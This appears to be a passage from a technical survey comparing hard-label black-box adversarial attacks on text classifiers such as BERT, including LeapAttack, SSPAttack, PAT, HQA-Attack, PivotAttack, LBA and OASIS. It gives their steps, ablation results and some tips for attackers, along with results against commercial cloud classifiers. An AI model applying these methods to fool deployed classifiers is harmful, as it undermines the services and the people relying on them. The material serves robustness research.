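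HLBB's scores are also odd. It came second to LeapAttack in most of the ordinary tests but had the lowest similarity of all seven attacks in each of the four tests with defended victim models. A smaller query budget for HLBB would explain this, but the paper gives no query counts for these tests.

### How much the direction contributes

Ye and colleagues' ablation study removes parts of the attack one at a time and is more informative than anything they published on TextHoaxer. With WordCNN as the victim, it tests two reduced versions. One estimates directions but skips restoring words in step 1. The other restores words, then chooses synonyms at random instead of using the estimate. Each cell gives the similarity score, then the perturbation rate.

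| Dataset | After initialisation | Direction, no restoring | Restoring, random synonyms | LeapAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 18.0%, 38.9% | 63.5%, 12.9% | 62.2%, 13.0% | 68.6%, 10.7% |
| AG News | 30.4%, 43.9% | 69.9%, 15.5% | 70.5%, 13.3% | 78.9%, 9.0% |
| Yahoo | 27.5%, 32.8% | 68.4%, 10.9% | 71.9%, 8.4% | 78.2%, 5.6% |
| Yelp | 17.3%, 39.0% | 59.4%, 18.3% | 78.3%, 9.0% | 86.2%, 5.8% |
| IMDB | 34.2%, 31.3% | 69.1%, 13.6% | 89.1%, 4.5% | 92.9%, 2.9% |

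On IMDB, similarity rises by 58.7 points between initialisation and the final text. The version with random synonyms gains 54.9 points, or 94% of that rise, and on the other datasets it gains between 83% and 89% of the rise. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the estimated direction.

Using the estimated direction instead of random synonyms improves similarity by 3.8 to 8.4 points. It also reduces the number of changed words by about a third on every dataset except MR, where the reduction is 17%. An average IMDB review has about six changed words instead of ten. Without the estimate, LeapAttack would have had a lower similarity than both HLBB and TextHoaxer against the same victim on all five datasets, rather than a higher one.

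Restoring words matters most for long texts. On MR, the version without it does 1.3 points better than the version with random synonyms. On Yelp and IMDB, it does about 19 and 20 points worse. Random initialisation replaced about eight words in an average MR sentence but almost 60 in a Yelp review. With so many words replaced, most estimates are probably zero. The perturbation rate still falls considerably, most likely because step 4 goes back to the original text and stops adding words once the label is wrong.

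Ye and colleagues conclude that the estimate becomes inaccurate away from the boundary and steers the search in the wrong direction. The ablation can't confirm this, because restoring words also improves a text directly, even if the estimate gets no better. A more direct test would be to compute the true gradient of a victim model whose parameters are known, and measure how closely the estimate matches it before and after restoring words.

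The comparison with random synonyms may also be unfair because the full attack can use more queries. For each changed word, it uses up to seven queries per iteration: one to test the original word, five for the synonyms and one when it puts in the new word. The version with random synonyms needs only two. Ye and colleagues report no query counts for the ablation. If both versions ran for 100 iterations, the full attack used about three times as many queries, and the random version might have closed part of the gap with the same number.

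Besides helping to estimate a direction, the five labels show which synonyms work at each position, and the full attack leaves a word unchanged when all five are the same. An attacker could use the same labels without any vectors by switching to the successful synonym with the highest similarity. A comparison with that version would show whether the geometry itself helps, but the paper doesn't include one.

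### More samples, same results

Ye and colleagues also varied k, the number of synonyms per estimate, in attacks on WordLSTM. Between k = 3 and k = 10, similarity changed by less than one percentage point on every dataset. On IMDB, it was 91.5% with three synonyms and 91.4% with ten. The perturbation rate was slightly higher with ten than with three on all five datasets, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

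They take this as evidence that the attack is stable and the estimator reasonable. But if the accuracy of the direction mattered much, the texts should have been better with k = 10 than with k = 3, and they were not, even though the attack used more queries. Going from three to ten samples should nearly halve the random error of the average, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Larger samples also produce fewer zero vectors. At a position where 90% of the synonyms leave the label wrong, three draws give a mixed set of answers 27% of the time, and ten draws do so 65% of the time.

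One possible explanation is that a rough direction is enough. The attack chooses from at most 50 words, so many different directions lead to the same word, and the next round of restoring undoes some of the poor choices. Another is that the direction matters little, and the benefit comes from changing only the words where the answers differ. The published results fit both explanations, and either way they cast doubt on the claim in *LBA* that LeapAttack makes gradient estimation more accurate.

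An attacker would therefore do better to use fewer samples. With k = 3, each changed word needs up to five queries per iteration instead of seven, so an iteration with eight changed words would take at most 40 queries instead of 56, apparently with no loss of quality.

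## Successors of 2023 and 2024: SSPAttack, HQA-Attack, PAT and HyGloadAttack

LeapAttack ignores similarity when it chooses a synonym, and it discards the texts it has already tested. Its successors changed this step in different ways. SSPAttack, PAT and HQA-Attack appeared at conferences in 2023, and HyGloadAttack appeared in a journal in 2024. The three conference papers share an author with the LeapAttack paper and use the same victim models and 50-word synonym sets, so some of their results can be compared.

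### SSPAttack: an anchor instead of a gradient

Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *SSPAttack*, object that TextHoaxer's gradient estimates may be inaccurate and that its random sampling wastes queries. Their attack keeps TextHoaxer's random initialisation and word vectors but computes no gradient. The attacker already knows where the original word lies among the word vectors, so SSPAttack looks for a usable synonym close to it. After initialisation, it repeats five steps:

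1. **Restore original words.** The attack uses HLBB's procedure.
2. **Order the positions.** It draws the changed positions at random, with a chance proportional to e^(d²), where d is the distance between the original word and its replacement. Distant replacements therefore tend to come first.
3. **Find an anchor.** The attack submits the text with five random synonyms at the chosen position. The anchor is the synonym most similar to the original word among those that leave the label wrong.
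4. **Move towards the original word.** The attack drops every synonym that is closer to the original word than to the anchor. It sorts the rest by similarity to the original word and submits them in that order until one leaves the label wrong.
5. **Rebuild the text.** The attack puts the new word into the original text. If the label is still correct, it moves on to the next position and adds another word.

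For example, suppose the original word is at (0, 0), and a synonym at (a, b) leaves the label wrong when 3a + 4b > 12. The current replacement is at (6, 0), and the synonym set also has words at (3, 3), (1, 3) and (1, 1). With an anchor at (3, 3), the attack drops the word at (1, 1) because it is closer to the original word than to the anchor. It then tries the closest remaining word, at (1, 3), and the label stays wrong. The replacement is now 3.2 from the original word instead of 6.

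SSPAttack therefore still approximates the boundary. It uses the plane halfway between the anchor, which leaves the label wrong, and the original word, which usually restores the correct label. The true boundary may be anywhere between them, so the attack can miss a usable synonym on the original word's side of the plane.

The pseudocode instead uses the first sampled synonym that leaves the label wrong as the anchor, however distant it is. A more distant anchor moves the plane further from the original word, so the attack would drop more of the closest synonyms.

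Against BERT, SSPAttack changed fewer words than TextHoaxer on all five classification datasets, and its similarity was 6.0 to 9.7 points higher. Liu and colleagues state no query budget for these tests. HLBB's scores are close to those it reached after thousands of queries in the *LeapAttack* tests, so the attacks probably ran until they stopped improving. On IMDB with WordLSTM, SSPAttack also beat TextHoaxer and HLBB at 100, 400, 700 and 1,000 queries.

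The largest gain was on SNLI, where SSPAttack's similarity was 54.0% and TextHoaxer's was 37.6%. Both attacks changed about 16% of the words, or just over one word per text, so nearly all of the gain must come from choosing better synonyms. This supports the explanation that LeapAttack scored poorly on short texts because it chose synonyms without considering similarity.

### PAT: the same direction, a nearer word

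In *PAT*, Ye and colleagues criticise the estimated gradients they used in TextHoaxer and LeapAttack. They argue that synonyms exist only at scattered points, so an attack that estimates a direction and then looks for a word to match it will make errors. PAT instead compares each synonym with two prototypes, which are averages of word vectors.

It starts with random initialisation and then runs 100 iterations. Each iteration restores original words as LeapAttack does, then does the following at each position that is still changed:

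1. **Sample.** PAT submits the text with five random synonyms. If all five give the same answer, the current word stays.
2. **Average.** The adversarial prototype c₊ is the average vector of the synonyms that left the label wrong. The non-adversarial prototype c₋ is the average of those that restored the correct label.
3. **Filter.** PAT keeps only the synonyms that are closer to c₊ than to c₋.
4. **Choose.** For each remaining synonym s, it computes the projection (s − c₋) · (c₊ − c₋) / ‖c₊ − c₋‖. It takes the synonym with the smallest projection that also leaves the label wrong.

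The plane halfway between the prototypes is PAT's estimate of the boundary, and the last step picks the usable word nearest to it.

This is less of a break with gradients than it seems. If m of k sampled synonyms leave the label wrong, LeapAttack's estimate is

g = 2m(k − m) / (k(k − 1)) · (c₊ − c₋).

Both attacks therefore get the same direction from the same five labels, and both leave the word unchanged when the labels agree. They differ in which word they choose.

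In the worked example for LeapAttack, the prototypes were at (2, 2) and (−1, 0), and the estimated boundary is 1.8 from the second prototype. The projections are 2.5 for A, 3.3 for B, 5.0 for C and 5.3 for the untested word F. LeapAttack chose F, but PAT chooses A, which is just across the estimated boundary.

PAT assumes that a word closer to the boundary changes the meaning less. But the projection measures distance in only one direction, so a word at (−4, 9) would have the same projection as A despite being almost 11 away from it. PAT doesn't directly use the original word's position when choosing a word.

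The estimated boundary is also rough. PAT would filter out the current word, at (0, 0), because it is closer to the non-adversarial prototype, even though the classifier still mislabels the text with that word in place.

### Similarity against the number of changes

Ye and colleagues ran every attack until it stopped improving. The table below gives the similarity score followed by the perturbation rate against WordCNN. The last column comes from the *SSPAttack* paper. Comparing it with the others is reasonable because the two papers report identical scores for TextHoaxer and HLBB against WordCNN and WordLSTM, to three decimal places in the perturbation rate.

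| Dataset | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | PAT | SSPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 68.4%, 12.1% | 68.6%, 10.7% | 69.9%, 10.6% | 74.4%, 10.8% |
| AG News | 74.2%, 12.5% | 78.9%, 9.0% | 81.6%, 7.9% | 82.8%, 8.2% |
| Yahoo | 75.0%, 7.6% | 78.2%, 5.6% | 80.1%, 5.1% | 82.6%, 5.3% |
| Yelp | 81.3%, 8.5% | 86.2%, 5.8% | 88.0%, 5.3% | 88.8%, 5.4% |
| IMDB | 90.2%, 4.3% | 92.9%, 2.9% | 93.7%, 2.6% | 94.0%, 2.7% |

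PAT beat LeapAttack on both measures on all five datasets with all three victims, by 0.8 to 3.1 points of similarity. Some of this gain may come from a longer search. Against BERT, PAT needed 3,354 queries on IMDB before it stopped improving, 20% more than LeapAttack. But on AG News its similarity was still 2.5 points higher with almost the same number of queries (2,607 against 2,572), so its rule for choosing words probably helps.

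In all 15 tests, SSPAttack has higher similarity than PAT but also a higher perturbation rate. Its higher similarity is unsurprising because it favors words close to the original. PAT's direction may help it find synonyms that make other changes unnecessary, but its perturbation rate is lower by at most 0.9 percentage points. SSPAttack may also have used a different number of queries.

In an ablation of PAT on AG News, choosing synonyms at random instead of using prototypes after restoring words lowered similarity from 81.6% to 70.9% and raised the perturbation rate from 7.9% to 13.1%. Always choosing the synonym most similar to the original word was even worse, at 68.8% and 14.5%, probably because this rule proposes the same word in every iteration and the search soon runs out of new candidates. SSPAttack avoids this problem by checking the label and moving to the next synonym if the first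 fails.

As with LeapAttack, taking more samples had little effect. When Ye and colleagues raised the number of synonyms sampled per estimate from three to ten, similarity stayed between 80.8% and 81.6%.

PAT was also tested on commercial sentiment classifiers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, using 100 MR sentences for each. Accuracy fell from 74% to 0% on Google's service, from 69% to 1% on Amazon's and from 71% to 6% on Microsoft's. These drops come from random initialisation, so they aren't evidence that prototypes are useful. Similarity was between 61.9% and 67.2%, with no other attack for comparison.

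### HQA-Attack: a direction that needs no queries

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, share their first author with SSPAttack but bring back an estimated direction. They get it from similarity scores instead of labels. After random initialisation, each iteration has six steps:

1. **Restore original words.** The attack restores as many as it can, using a more thorough procedure than LeapAttack's.
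2. **Order the positions.** It draws the changed positions at random, with a chance proportional to 2 − d, where d is the cosine distance between the original word and its replacement. This slightly favours close replacements, whereas SSPAttack favours distant ones.
3. **Find a transition word.** The attack submits the text with five random synonyms at the chosen position. Among those that leave the label wrong, it picks the one that makes the whole text most similar to the original.
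4. **Estimate a direction.** It draws five synonyms of the transition word and calculates the text's similarity score with each, without querying the victim.
5. **Choose a word.** From the original word's synonym set, it takes the word whose difference vector from the transition word has the highest cosine with this direction, provided that the label stays wrong.
6. **Rebuild the text.** Starting from the original text, the attack adds the new words one at a time until the label is wrong. If the label is still correct at the end, it brings back earlier replacements.

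Let v be the vector of the transition word and s its similarity score, and let v_j and s_j be the same for the j-th sampled synonym. The direction is

u = Σ α_j (v_j − v), with α_j = (s_j − s) / Σ|s_l − s|.

A synonym that raises similarity pulls the direction towards itself, and one that lowers it pushes the direction away.

Suppose the attack works on the same words as in the SSPAttack example and has chosen the word at (3, 3) as the transition word, with a similarity of 0.70. It samples these synonyms:

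| Synonym | Similarity | Difference vector | Weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.80 | (−2, −2) | 0.4 |
| (1, 3) | 0.75 | (−2, 0) | 0.2 |
| (6, 0) | 0.60 | (3, −3) | −0.4 |

The direction is

u = 0.4 × (−2, −2) + 0.2 × (−2, 0) − 0.4 × (3, −3) = (−2.4, 0.4).

The word at (1, 3) has the highest cosine with u, at 0.99, and the word at (1, 1) has 0.58. The attack tries (1, 3) and keeps it because the label stays wrong. Using the direction saved a query here, because an attack that tried the most similar word first would have started with (1, 1), which restores the correct label.

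HQA-Attack follows the slope of the similarity score, as TextHoaxer does, but estimates a direction from real synonyms and picks a word by cosine, as LeapAttack does. The direction depends on the boundary only through the choice of transition word, so the formula doesn't ensure that the attack will avoid words like (1, 1).

As with TextHoaxer, the attacker could calculate the similarity scores exactly instead of estimating their slope, so the direction only determines the order in which the attack tests the synonyms. Liu and colleagues write that the transition word avoids a search through the whole synonym set, but by their own analysis, choosing a single word can require a query for every word in the set.

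They varied the number of sampled synonyms in step 4 between 5 and 15. Against WordLSTM, similarity changed by at most 0.3 points on any dataset. The extra samples require no queries and should make the direction more accurate, so the attack apparently gains little from greater accuracy.

### Restoring words more thoroughly

HQA-Attack ranks the original words again after every word it restores, whereas HLBB and LeapAttack rank them only once. If restoring a word brings back the correct label, the attack tries the next word instead. It stops only when restoring any single remaining word would bring back the correct label.

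Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that each restored word changes the similarity scores of the others. Continuing after a failure may matter more, because one failed restoration no longer ends the step.

The new procedure can also use fewer queries, because it ranks the words by similarity without first testing each one on the victim. In the earlier example, LeapAttack used 11 queries for eight changed words, three of which could be restored. HQA-Attack needs 8 queries if those three words rank highest, but 23 if they rank lowest. For 60 changed words, it needs 1,830 queries in the worst case.

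Liu and colleagues tested the restoration procedure on its own by adding it to LeapAttack. Against WordCNN, LeapAttack's similarity rose by 2.1 points on MR, 2.8 on AG News, 0.3 on Yahoo, 1.4 on Yelp and 1.1 on IMDB, and the perturbation rate fell slightly on every dataset. HQA-Attack's similarity was 3.4 to 11.9 points higher than the original LeapAttack's in the same tests, so better restoration alone accounts for between 4% and about a third of the difference.

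### Results with 1,000 queries

The main tests use TextHoaxer's budget of 1,000 queries per text. Each cell gives the similarity score and then the perturbation rate against BERT.

| Dataset | HQA-Attack | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 74.2%, 11.1% | 67.3%, 11.9% | 61.6%, 14.6% |
| AG News | 73.8%, 11.0% | 63.2%, 15.8% | 62.6%, 16.1% |
| Yahoo | 76.4%, 5.6% | 70.2%, 6.8% | 66.7%, 7.4% |
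| Yelp | 81.9%, 6.8% | 73.8%, 9.6% | 72.7%, 9.9% |
| IMDB | 89.2%, 3.6% | 84.7%, 5.2% | 84.0%, 5.0% |
| SNLI | 54.2%, 16.0% | 38.7%, 16.6% | 35.0%, 19.9% |
| MNLI | 64.7%, 12.1% | 52.9%, 12.7% | 49.1%, 15.7% |
| mMNLI | 65.4%, 11.5% | 54.4%, 12.5% | 50.2%, 15.1% |

HQA-Attack has the best scores in every row, but the result for LeapAttack on MR is suspicious. In its own paper, LeapAttack reached 68.0% on MR and stopped improving after 750 queries. It should have scored about the same here with 1,000 queries, but it scored 61.6%. Liu and colleagues may have run it with different settings, which would make its other scores doubtful too.

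A safer comparison uses LeapAttack's own results, which had no query limit. With only 1,000 queries, HQA-Attack still has higher similarity on four of the five classification datasets and is 0.1 points behind on IMDB, so its advantage in similarity doesn't depend on the doubtful runs. Its advantage in the number of changed words might, because LeapAttack changed fewer words on all five datasets, though the two are almost level on AG News.

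Liu and colleagues also attacked two newer models, T5 and DeBERTa. HQA-Attack had the highest similarity on all five classification datasets against both models. On Yahoo, however, it changed more words than TextHoaxer did (10.4% versus 7.7% for T5, and 10.1% versus 9.4% for DeBERTa).

The paper doesn't compare HQA-Attack with SSPAttack. On the three inference datasets, SSPAttack had reached 54.0%, 64.0% and 65.1%, within 0.7 points of HQA-Attack, without estimating any direction. On Yahoo, Yelp and IMDB, SSPAttack did better, though probably with more queries.

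### Google and Alibaba

Liu and colleagues also attacked commercial classifiers from Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, using 100 MR sentences of at least 20 words, with 350 queries for each attack. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. Each cell gives the similarity score, the perturbation rate and the perplexity.

| Service | HQA-Attack | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack |
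|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 81.8%, 7.1%, 244 | 76.1%, 7.2%, 253 | 73.2%, 10.7%, 295 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 83.4%, 6.2%, 255 | 78.3%, 6.2%, 261 | 77.7%, 7.2%, 285 |

HQA-Attack's lead over TextHoaxer comes from its choice of synonyms rather than from changing fewer words. Its perturbation rate on Google's service was only 0.06 percentage points lower than TextHoaxer's, a difference of roughly one or two words in the whole sample.

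SSPAttack had been tested on the same two services with 750 queries. Its similarity was 80.3% on Google's and 84.1% on Alibaba's, compared with 74.8% and 77.7% for TextHoaxer. TextHoaxer scored lower with 750 queries than with 350, so the sentences or the services probably differed between the tests. SSPAttack led TextHoaxer by 5.5 and 6.4 points, about the same as HQA-Attack's leads of 5.7 and 5.1.

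### What remains without a direction

The HQA-Attack paper also reports an ablation with WordCNN as the victim. One reduced version skips restoring words. Another restores words, then replaces each changed word with a random synonym that keeps the text misclassified, so it uses neither a transition word nor a direction. The table includes TextHoaxer and LeapAttack with the same victim and budget. Each cell gives the similarity score, then the perturbation rate.

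| Dataset | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack, no restoring | HQA-Attack, random synonyms | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 68.6%, 12.1% | 63.2%, 14.0% | 74.4%, 12.6% | 74.2%, 11.7% | 75.1%, 11.2% |
| AG News | 73.9%, 12.7% | 72.0%, 12.8% | 80.2%, 16.5% | 79.3%, 11.3% | 82.7%, 8.8% |
| Yahoo | 74.8%, 7.7% | 74.3%, 7.8% | 73.1%, 16.0% | 79.7%, 7.4% | 82.4%, 6.1% |
| Yelp | 81.3%, 8.5% | 80.1%, 8.8% | 71.6%, 19.3% | 85.2%, 7.9% | 87.8%, 6.3% |
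| IMDB | 88.8%, 4.2% | 89.7%, 3.9% | 72.9%, 17.2% | 92.2%, 3.9% | 93.1%, 3.3% |

The version with random synonyms has higher similarity than both gradient-based attacks on every dataset, by 3.4 to 5.6 points over TextHoaxer and 2.5 to 11.0 points over LeapAttack. An attacker with 1,000 queries would therefore do better to test random synonyms carefully than to estimate a gradient as either attack does.

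Adding the transition word and the direction improves similarity by another 0.9 to 3.4 points and reduces the number of changed words by 4% on MR and 16% to 22% on the other datasets. These gains are useful, but the ablation removes the two parts together. The transition word alone might provide most of the benefit, since it is the best of five tested synonyms. Testing a version of HQA-Attack that stops at the transition word would show whether the direction adds anything.

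LeapAttack's own ablation also combined restoring with random synonyms, and that version scored 3 to 12 points lower than this one against the same victim. Initialisation can't explain the difference, because the starting texts had nearly the same similarity in both papers. More thorough restoring explains part of it, but it raised LeapAttack's similarity by at most 2.8 points.

The rest may come from details that get little attention in the papers. HQA-Attack accepts a random synonym only if the label stays wrong. If three attempts to improve a text fail, it returns to an earlier text and tries again, as SSPAttack does. On every dataset, the gap between the two versions with random synonyms is larger than the gain from HQA-Attack's transition word and direction combined.

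Estimated directions can still be useful, since PAT and LeapAttack both did much better with them than with random synonyms in their own ablations. But an estimate helps most when it replaces a weak random search, and HQA-Attack's random search is already strong.

### HyGloadAttack: a matrix and a different start

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *HyGloadAttack*, return to TextHoaxer's perturbation matrix and combine it with other kinds of search. 郑 (2024), in *文本分类硬标签黑盒模型的对抗样本生成方法研究*, a set of seminar slides on hard-label text attacks, summarises the attack in three steps:

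1. **Replace globally.** The attack replaces words throughout the text to get a first adversarial example.
2. **Search nearby.** It uses a perturbation matrix in the word-vector space to find other adversarial examples close to this one.
3. **Choose synonyms.** It picks the synonyms that give the highest similarity while the text stays adversarial.

The second step comes from TextHoaxer, while the third has the same aim as the synonym search in SSPAttack.

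Liang and colleagues describe the combination as a way to mitigate local optima, which are texts that no single small change can improve even though a better text exists. Suppose an adversarial text has two changed words. Both are already the best usable synonyms, and restoring either original word would bring back the correct label. Changing a third word might make it possible to restore both. An attack with TextHoaxer's matrix can make that change, unlike LeapAttack and PAT.

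The global start may help with the same problem. Ordinary random initialisation limits LeapAttack and PAT to the positions replaced before the label changed. If HyGloadAttack replaces every eligible word, its later steps can work on any of those positions, but it also starts further from the original text and has more words to restore.

Any improvement over TextHoaxer could therefore come from the new start or the final choice of synonyms, even if the matrix contributes nothing. Giving TextHoaxer the same start would separate the effect of the start from the effects of the other two. A small query budget is also a greater handicap when there are extra words to restore, and Liang and colleagues later tested HyGloadAttack with only 100 queries per text.

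## PivotAttack, LBA and OASIS: newer ways to search

HyGloadAttack starts far from the original text, and TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack also begin with many unnecessary replacements. Liang and colleagues argue that working back towards the original from such a text takes too many queries. Their PivotAttack, released in March 2026, starts from the original text and looks for the few words worth replacing.

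Later that year, LBA (July) filtered random changes before using queries on them, and OASIS (August) ran several existing attacks in a row. All three papers also test TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, mostly under stricter rules than those used in 2022.

### Learning from labels which words matter

Two earlier attacks, TextHacker (2022) and LimeAttack (2024), already used labels to estimate which words matter most.

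TextHacker starts from an adversarial text and gives every permitted word at every position an initial weight of zero. At each step, it changes up to five of the replaced words, either restoring the original or trying another synonym, and then checks the label.

If TextHacker restores one original word and the label stays wrong, the original word's weight rises by 0.5 and the replacement's falls by 1, so the position's total falls by 0.5. If the correct label returns, the signs reverse and the total rises by 0.5. Positions with low totals matter less to the attack, so TextHacker changes them more often.

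Yu and colleagues tested the attack without these weights on IMDB reviews with BERT. The success rate fell only from 81.5% to 79.6%, but the perturbation rate rose from 3.4% to 6.2%. The full attack beat TextHoaxer on all five classification datasets against BERT, by 2.7 to 11.2 points.

LimeAttack starts from the original text. It submits as many copies as the text has words, each with random words masked, and fits a linear model that predicts the label from the remaining words. It replaces the words with large coefficients first. If every copy gets the same label, the coefficients give no information about which words matter. An average Yahoo text has 151 words, so 100 queries are too few for one copy per word.

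In a test with 1,000 queries in *LimeAttack*, the ranking raised the success rate against BERT on MR to 39.3%, from 30.1% with words chosen at random.

### PivotAttack: words that hold the label in place

LimeAttack's linear model scores each word separately, but words can also work together. PivotAttack therefore looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that keeps the label stable while the rest of the text changes. For a candidate set S, it estimates

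p_S = the probability that f(z) = f(x),

where z is a copy of x that keeps every word in S and masks others at random. The attack has four steps:

1. **List candidates.** Each word in the text forms a candidate set of its own.
2. **Test them.** The attack submits masked copies and records how often the label stays the same.
3. **Grow the best set.** If its p_S is below 0.85, the attack adds each remaining word in turn to make new candidates, and tests again.
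4. **Replace the pivot words.** It tries near-synonyms from the counter-fitted vectors and favours those that keep the text most similar to the original.

In one MR example, the attack first picks "great", which isn't enough by itself to keep the label unchanged. Adding "character" brings the pair above the threshold.

Step 2 is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate set is a machine and each query is a pull. PivotAttack uses the KL-LUCB algorithm, which directs queries to the candidate sets that are hardest to tell apart instead of testing all equally. This search can use up to 80 of the attack's 100 queries.

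The procedure's guarantee is very weak at the settings Liang and colleagues use, though they present it as rigorous. They allow an error of 0.9 in p_S and a failure probability of 0.85, so the chosen set is guaranteed only a 15% chance or better of having a p_S within 0.9 of the best set's. Since p_S lies between 0 and 1, almost any set is that close.

The idea also has a weakness, because the words that are enough to keep a label unchanged aren't always the ones whose replacement would change it. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", either word alone might keep the label positive, so replacing "wonderful" could have no effect on it.

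In an ablation with WordLSTM, replacing the pivot words with a randomly chosen set lowered PivotAttack's success rate from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. The random version still beat LeapAttack (45.2% and 10.9%) and TextHoaxer (42.8% and 9.5%), so part of PivotAttack's lead comes from something other than the pivot words, probably from starting with the original text.

### Results with 100 queries

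The main tests add two datasets. Amazon contains product reviews, and SST-2 contains short sentences from film reviews, both labeled positive or negative. Each cell gives the success rate and then the perturbation rate against BERT.

| Attack | MR | SST-2 | Yahoo | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack | 47.5%, 5.9% | 30.6%, 6.4% | 39.7%, 1.9% | 9.7%, 1.0% | 15.5%, 2.2% |
| HyGloadAttack | 41.3%, 5.7% | 25.0%, 6.7% | 36.0%, 3.4% | 9.7%, 2.1% | 16.3%, 3.3% |
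| LimeAttack | 40.1%, 5.8% | 27.2%, 6.1% | 36.6%, 3.0% | 7.2%, 2.6% | 13.4%, 2.5% |
| TextHacker | 38.5%, 6.2% | 19.2%, 6.9% | 34.6%, 3.9% | 7.4%, 2.5% | 14.8%, 3.6% |
| LeapAttack | 37.6%, 5.0% | 22.5%, 6.2% | 32.2%, 2.9% | 6.1%, 2.6% | 12.0%, 2.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 37.0%, 4.9% | 18.7%, 5.7% | 29.6%, 2.9% | 5.8%, 3.4% | 11.1%, 2.7% |

PivotAttack leads LeapAttack by 3.5 to 9.9 points. But HyGloadAttack ties with PivotAttack on Yelp and beats it on Amazon, and TextHacker ties with it on both datasets when the victim is WordCNN.

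The comparison may also favour PivotAttack because its limit on changed words can rise. The limit starts at 10% and increases with the number of unused queries divided by the length of the text, up to a maximum. In a 20-word sentence, two unused queries raise it by 10 percentage points. With a fixed limit of 10%, PivotAttack's success rate against WordLSTM was 47.2% on MR and 14.4% on Yelp. If the other attacks had the same fixed limit, as in the *LimeAttack* tests, PivotAttack would be slightly behind LimeAttack on MR (48.3%) and TextHacker on Yelp (14.5%).

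PivotAttack outperforms LeapAttack and TextHoaxer, but the comparison leaves out their successor HQA-Attack, which *SEP-Attack* (2026) calls the state of the art. The results therefore don't show whether PivotAttack beats HQA-Attack.

These success rates are far below the near-total success reported in the 2022 papers, where initialisation could replace as many words as it needed. A 10% limit allows about two changes in an average MR sentence and 13 in a Yelp review. In the *LeapAttack* ablation, initialisation replaced almost 60 words per Yelp review. If each replacement takes one query and testing each original word takes another, LeapAttack uses up 100 queries before it restores any words. The label is wrong by then, but the text has far too many changes for the attack to count as a success.

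### LBA: filtering changes before spending queries

*LBA* instead criticises LeapAttack and its relatives for having fewer positions to choose from as they restore words. LBA can return to any position where initialisation replaced a word, even after restoring the original, but it still can't use positions that initialisation left unchanged.

After the usual random initialisation, LBA repeats four steps:

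1. **Propose a change.** It picks one of those positions at random and puts in a random synonym.
2. **Score the new text.** The score combines similarity, the number of changed words, grammar and predictability. It also includes a weight for the position, based on how often changes there have produced adversarial texts.
3. **Accept or reject it.** A text with a better score than the current one is more likely to pass, but a worse one sometimes passes too.
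4. **Query the victim.** Only texts that pass use a query. If the label is wrong, LBA tries to restore more original words.

LBA's accept-or-reject rule comes from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Metropolis-Hastings corrects for the way it proposes candidates. LBA proposes synonyms uniformly at random but applies a correction based on similarity, so the convergence guarantee of Metropolis-Hastings doesn't carry over. As printed, the correction also makes LBA slightly less likely to accept a text that is closer to the original.

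LBA sets no explicit limit on the number of words changed. All the hard-label attacks use the same initialisation, so they have the same success rate. With the smallest budgets, that rate was 90.7% on MR, 78.0% on AG News, 97.1% on Yelp and 87.3% on IMDB. The table shows results for BERT at the smallest and largest budgets, with similarity followed by the perturbation rate.

| Dataset, queries | LBA | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
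|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 | 84.8%, 14.0% | 79.4%, 21.6% | 77.4%, 23.6% | 76.1%, 25.2% |
| MR, 150 | 87.4%, 12.1% | 85.3%, 15.8% | 86.6%, 14.7% | 87.4%, 14.4% |
| AG News, 100 | 85.0%, 14.3% | 78.8%, 25.4% | 72.9%, 31.8% | 71.8%, 33.7% |
| AG News, 300 | 86.5%, 12.7% | 84.2%, 17.7% | 86.2%, 15.8% | 86.5%, 14.9% |
| Yelp, 200 | 92.6%, 8.2% | 85.8%, 17.2% | 79.9%, 23.0% | 79.4%, 23.7% |
| Yelp, 600 | 94.2%, 6.6% | 91.0%, 11.3% | 90.2%, 12.6% | 90.0%, 12.9% |
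| IMDB, 400 | 97.3%, 4.2% | 90.3%, 14.1% | 84.4%, 19.9% | 86.4%, 17.9% |
| IMDB, 1,000 | 97.7%, 3.7% | 94.5%, 8.8% | 93.5%, 9.3% | 92.9%, 10.1% |

LBA's advantage is greatest when the query budget is small. On MR and AG News, HQA-Attack matches LBA's similarity with the largest budget, though it changes more words. TextHoaxer beats LeapAttack with the smallest budget on every dataset, but LeapAttack overtakes it on MR and AG News as the budget grows. This fits the earlier finding that TextHoaxer improves quickly and then stops.

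LBA's lead over HQA-Attack is less certain on IMDB. HQA-Attack's own paper reports a perturbation rate of 3.6% with 1,000 queries, whereas LBA's tests found 10.1% for HQA-Attack and 3.7% for LBA. The BERT victim models may differ, and LBA's tests count the queries used for initialisation, which HQA-Attack's tests may not have done.

An ablation on MR suggests that most of the benefit comes from the filter. Without the position weights, LBA changed 16.6% of the words, compared with 14.0% for the full attack and 21.6% for TextHoaxer. The filter on text quality therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over TextHoaxer, without using anything learned from earlier labels. (The paper says that this test used 100 queries, but the result for the full attack matches the one with 50.)

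### OASIS: several attacks in a row

*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) builds on the observation that different attacks succeed on different texts. It runs three attacks in sequence with a shared budget of 1,000 queries. If one fails, the next starts again from the original text. An attack succeeds only if it changes the label, replaces at most 10% of the words and keeps similarity at 0.9 or higher.

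A genetic algorithm chooses the attacks and their order from seven existing ones, using 100 MR sentences and a local copy of BERT. It favors chains with high success rates and few changed words. The chosen chain runs HQA-Attack first, then VIWHard (2025), which predicts important words with a separate local model, and finally TextHacker. It doesn't include TextHoaxer or LeapAttack.

There are only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possible chains, but Chen and colleagues say that testing all of them would be impractical. Their algorithm starts with 30 chains and runs for 10 generations. With 30 new chains per generation, it makes up to 330 evaluations, although some would be repeats.

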